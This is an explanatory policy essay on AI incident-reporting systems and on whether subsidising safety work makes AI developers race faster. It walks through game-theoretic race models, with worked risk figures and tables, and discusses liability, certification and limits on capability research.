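AI has much weaker arrangements for learning from accidents than aviation does. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two public databases of AI incidents, which had 905 and 657 entries in May 2024. Anyone can submit an incident to either, but neither offers an incentive to do so. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that there are no standard definitions or reporting formats. The databases include useful cases, such as a chatbot that told people with eating disorders to diet. But *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that they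 lack specialist investigators like those who find out why an aircraft crashed.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The office can keep the reports out of public records, but the law does not give developers immunity for what they report. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to report serious incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the researcher Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to improve the European system by separating reporting from liability and setting up independent investigators. If the same body regulates developers and investigates accidents, developers may hide incidents or politics may influence the findings.

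A funder could pay for such investigators and cover a developer's cost of working with them. It should not offer a large fixed sum for each report, because developers would file trivial ones. Immunity should also be narrower than a general pardon. A court could bar victims from using a confidential report as evidence but still make the developer pay for harm the victims could prove in other ways. The developer would then keep most of its reason to prevent accidents, and reporting one would not increase what it owes.

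Anonymity will probably protect AI developers less well than it protects pilots. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing written accounts with categories broad enough that each contains many reports. Because there are only a few leading developers, categories that hid the source might also hide the technical details that rivals need. An investigator could share those details privately with the other developers' safety teams, but those teams would often guess whose model had failed. The developer that reported the failure would therefore need legal limits on how its rivals and the government could use the report.

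## Does paying for safety make developers move faster?

Once someone else is paying for safety work, a developer can move its own money and chips from safety to capability research. Even if it spends the subsidy well, it may take more risks because its models have become safer. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a safety paper that presents a way to inspect and steer what happens inside a model, warns that this method may make people worry less about deceptive models, and that developers or countries may then race harder.

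*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a technology race and finds that rewarding developers that follow safety measures may speed up development while keeping their choices safe. Faster development is not always harmful, but a funder should worry when it brings back some of the risk that the funder paid to remove.

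### Money that the developer can move

In the earlier example, Matrix's credit exceeded the cost of its new safety work by $9.5 million, which Matrix could spend on anything, including faster development. With a fixed baseline, the credit did not cover the cost of the new work.

Spare cash may not change much at a rich developer, which has probably already paid for any capability research it expects to be profitable. It matters more to a developer that struggles to raise money. But even a rich developer may be unable to buy as many chips as it wants. If a funder donates computing time for safety work, the developer can move its own chips from that work to capability research, and an auditor who checks only the donated chips will not notice.

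### When cheaper computing lowers safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. A disaster destroys the prize and harms every developer.

Three numbers determine what happens when computing gets cheaper. If a developer uses 1% more computing for safety, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by α%. If it uses 1% more for performance, its performance rises by β%. But each 1% rise in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by θ%, because more capable models can be harder to make safe. A developer that buys 1% more computing for both purposes therefore changes its odds by about

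α − θβ percent.

Cheaper computing lowers safety if θ > α/β. Jensen and colleagues find that this condition still applies when identical developers choose how to divide their computing.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the developer doubles its computing for both purposes, the risk rises to 11.7% when θ is 1.5 but falls to 8.5% when θ is 0.5. Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI.

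Subsidising only one developer can also backfire if the subsidy is too small, because it may just intensify the race. A large enough subsidy makes the race safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can be careful without falling behind.

When higher performance makes safety much harder to achieve, a modest subsidy usually improves safety more if it goes to the developer that is better at producing performance. This widens that developer's lead and somewhat reduces the pressure on it, whereas subsidising the weaker developer would narrow the lead. When the trade-off between performance and safety is strongest, it is best to subsidise neither. When the trade-off is weak and either developer could cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the weaker one, because a developer that falls far behind starts cutting corners on safety.

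Whether it is better to support the more cautious developer depends on why it is cautious. If it thinks safety is hard to achieve and its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, supporting the cautious one is better, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs are closer, it may be better to support the rival. Supporting the rival is also often better if the cautious developer is cautious because it would lose more in a disaster. The rival would respond to a subsidy for the cautious developer by cutting corners to keep up, whereas the cautious developer would cut fewer corners if the rival received the money.

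Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them. Every subsidy in the model lowers the price of computing, whatever the computing is used for. A plain-language summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone is not a promising way to improve safety.

### The number of developers

The effect of extra resources may also depend on the number of developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety.

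Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe if there are fewer companies than a critical number, because they use some of the extra resources for safety, but it raises the risk if there are more. With more companies, they race even though each expects to lose from AGI on average. A catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

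UChicago Harris (2026), the department where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as suggesting that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support them. That would be hard to reconcile with competition policy, and a government would have to know the critical number. But the result is a useful warning that a generous general subsidy could attract new developers and make the race more dangerous.

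### When safer models encourage risk-taking

More resources can make developers move faster, but so can successful safety research, an effect known as risk compensation. Some drivers take more risks when they wear a seatbelt, though seatbelts still save lives. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a 2022 race model by Robert Trager and colleagues, says competition can make the effect much stronger. In that model, developers may respond to a safety breakthrough by building riskier, more capable systems until the entire safety benefit is gone. Small improvements may therefore not increase safety, but large ones do because developers eventually reach a level of performance that is too expensive to exceed.

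Gan estimates the size of this effect in a model of three competing developers. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At first, each developer uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety and the rest to serve customers. The period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

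The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition so that racing developers would choose to spend 50% of their computing on capability research.

A developer that slows down has more time to learn about safety before its models become dangerous. In the model, it accepts another month's delay only if this lowers the total of the monthly risks by at least

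*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly interest rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three developers, an interest rate of 0.25% a month, κ of 0.075 and π of 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 percentage points. If the developers decided together, they would accept any delay that lowered the total by 0.25 points, because delaying everyone by a month would not change who won.

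Better safety research leaves less risk for another month's delay to remove. The delay no longer meets the threshold, so the developers speed up.

| Change at every developer | Share of computing used for capability research | Risk if nobody sped up | Risk after they speed up | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| Safety gets 25% of computing instead of 5% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 26% |
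| Safety research is 1.25 times as productive | 61% | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times as productive | 78% | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice as productive | 95% | 32% | 44% | 29% |

The 46% risk is calculated from Gan's equations, while the other risks are Gan's results. Faster racing cancels 26–34% of the gain from more productive safety research, so most of the gain remains.

These figures may overstate how much developers would speed up. A developer that uses 25% of its computing for safety and 75% for capability research has no chips left to serve customers. Gan's model leaves out the lost revenue, which would probably limit how much real developers speed up.

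### Adding a limit on capability research

If the developers also followed the common limit on capability research that they would choose together, the risk would be 4.1% instead of 53.6%. But with safety at its usual 5%, this limit would allow only 0.06% of computing for capability research, and the period would last 69 months instead of 18.

A milder limit would still help. The AI Futures Project's example reserves 25% of computing for safety and 70% for customers, leaving 5% for capability research (Gan, 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). Gan's equations imply that this would stretch the period to 33 months and reduce the risk to about 12%, compared with 40% under the same 5% limit if safety stayed at its usual share. Paying for safety work and limiting speed therefore achieve much more together than either does alone.

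The starting risk could be much lower than 75%. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, though these are not estimates for a period of full-speed development. Gan also runs the model with a starting risk of 25% and finds that the common limit would cut the risk to 3.8% if safety keeps its usual share.

Gan reports the effect of the higher safety share only for a starting risk of 75%. Under the same equations, it would cut a starting risk of 25% to 12% if nobody sped up. But developers would still speed up in response to the safety work, so the risk would fall only to about 15%, which cancels about a fifth of the reduction.

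### How safety progress can encourage restraint

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two developers continually choose how fast to advance, while safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. Disaster is possible only when the leading developer's capability exceeds that level. Each developer can see and respond to what the other does.

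Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a share of the developers' top speed. A developer's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β (these are not the α and β in the computing model). Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is constant above the safe level. The developers can then sustain restraint if the risk is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), and racing remains a possible outcome if the risk is at most (1 − *g*)α.

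Suppose a developer's profits grow by about 20% a year when it advances at top speed and shrink by about 10% a year when its rival advances at top speed. The risk above the safe level is 8% a year.

| Safety progress, as a share of top speed | Restraint is possible if yearly risk is at least | Racing is possible if yearly risk is at most | Result when the risk is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 18% | Racing |
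| 50% | 5% | 10% | Either |
| 70% | 3% | 6% | Restraint |

Paying for safety research makes developers that show restraint move faster, but without adding any risk. These developers advance along with the safe level, so they give up less speed when safety progress is faster. They give up 90% of their top speed in the first row but only 30% in the last.

In the middle row, both developers would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. If each expects the other to race, both will race. This can remain possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the developers can, if the risk rises steadily with the distance above the safe level.

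Restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide their progress. A developer that can keep a new model secret for a year can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle row, with an interest rate of 12%, restraint would survive even if developers could hide their progress for 11 years. But if the yearly risk were 5.5% instead of 8%, restraint would break down once they could hide it for more than about 17 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside developers could shorten the time that progress stays hidden, which is another reason for a funder to pay for access.

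### Why the models disagree

Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's differ mainly in how safety research affects risk. In Gan's, it reduces every later risk by the same proportion, so moving fast becomes less dangerous but never safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it raises a limit below which there is no risk, so developers have a clear place to stop.

Developers in Gan's model also have fewer ways to respond to each other. Each decides once how to divide its computing for the whole period and cannot change the division if a rival speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each developer can threaten to race if the other does, which helps restrain both.

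Gan's model seems the better guide to most safety work today, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model can become before it is dangerous. But real developers watch and respond to one another, so Gan may be too pessimistic about restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's result would be more relevant if inspectors could establish a safe level of capability that the leading developers all accepted.

Jensen and colleagues, like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, are mainly concerned with extra resources, so their warnings about general subsidies may not apply to a safety method that a university develops and publishes. Publishing it gives developers no money, although they may still take more risks once they have the method.

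All four models leave out hidden effort. Gan's model assumes that developers know how much risk a month of safety research removes, though nobody has measured it. Careless safety work could reassure a developer without making its AI systems safer. Suppose the extra safety work in Gan's model did nothing, but developers believed it worked and raised capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing. The risk would then rise from 75% to 79%.

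### Which payments are most exposed

Unrestricted money and computing power are the forms of support most likely to make developers move faster. They can improve safety if there are few developers, or if better performance does not make safety much harder to achieve, but a funder is unlikely to know whether either is true.

A subsidy for safety spending is less likely to speed up development if it covers only spending above a fixed baseline, because the developer has to do new work to receive it. This protection is weaker if the developer can relabel other work as safety work. The developer may also move faster because of the new safety work, and if that work is careless, the funder could end up paying for false reassurance that raises the risk.

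Certification can exclude careless work if inspectors can recognise it. But the certified subsidy that quevivasbien describes covers performance as well as safety, so it also pays for speed. If the standard stayed fixed as models improved, a certified developer could speed up without doing more safety work. The funder could require more safety work for more capable models, or certify only developers that keep their capability research under a limit, which an auditor could check from computing logs.

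That limit should apply to all the leading developers. If one of the three developers in Gan's model cut its capability research to 0.06% of its computing, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common limit would achieve. A funder could offer an agreement that takes effect only when every leading developer has signed it.

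How much outcome payments encourage speed depends on what the funder measures. A bonus for a good test score or for solving a technical problem does not penalise speed, but a charge based on a developer's total risk does, because moving faster raises the charge. If each developer in Gan's model had to bear the full risk that its own research created for all three, it would cut capability research from 50% to 3.1% of its computing, even while still competing for the prize. The risk would fall from 75% to 33%, or from 25% to about 8%, depending on the starting level.

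That reduction is much larger than the one from the higher safety share, and it would be larger still if the charge included harm to the public. But because of limited liability, the funder would have to collect the charge in advance, based on an estimate of how much risk each developer's speed adds.
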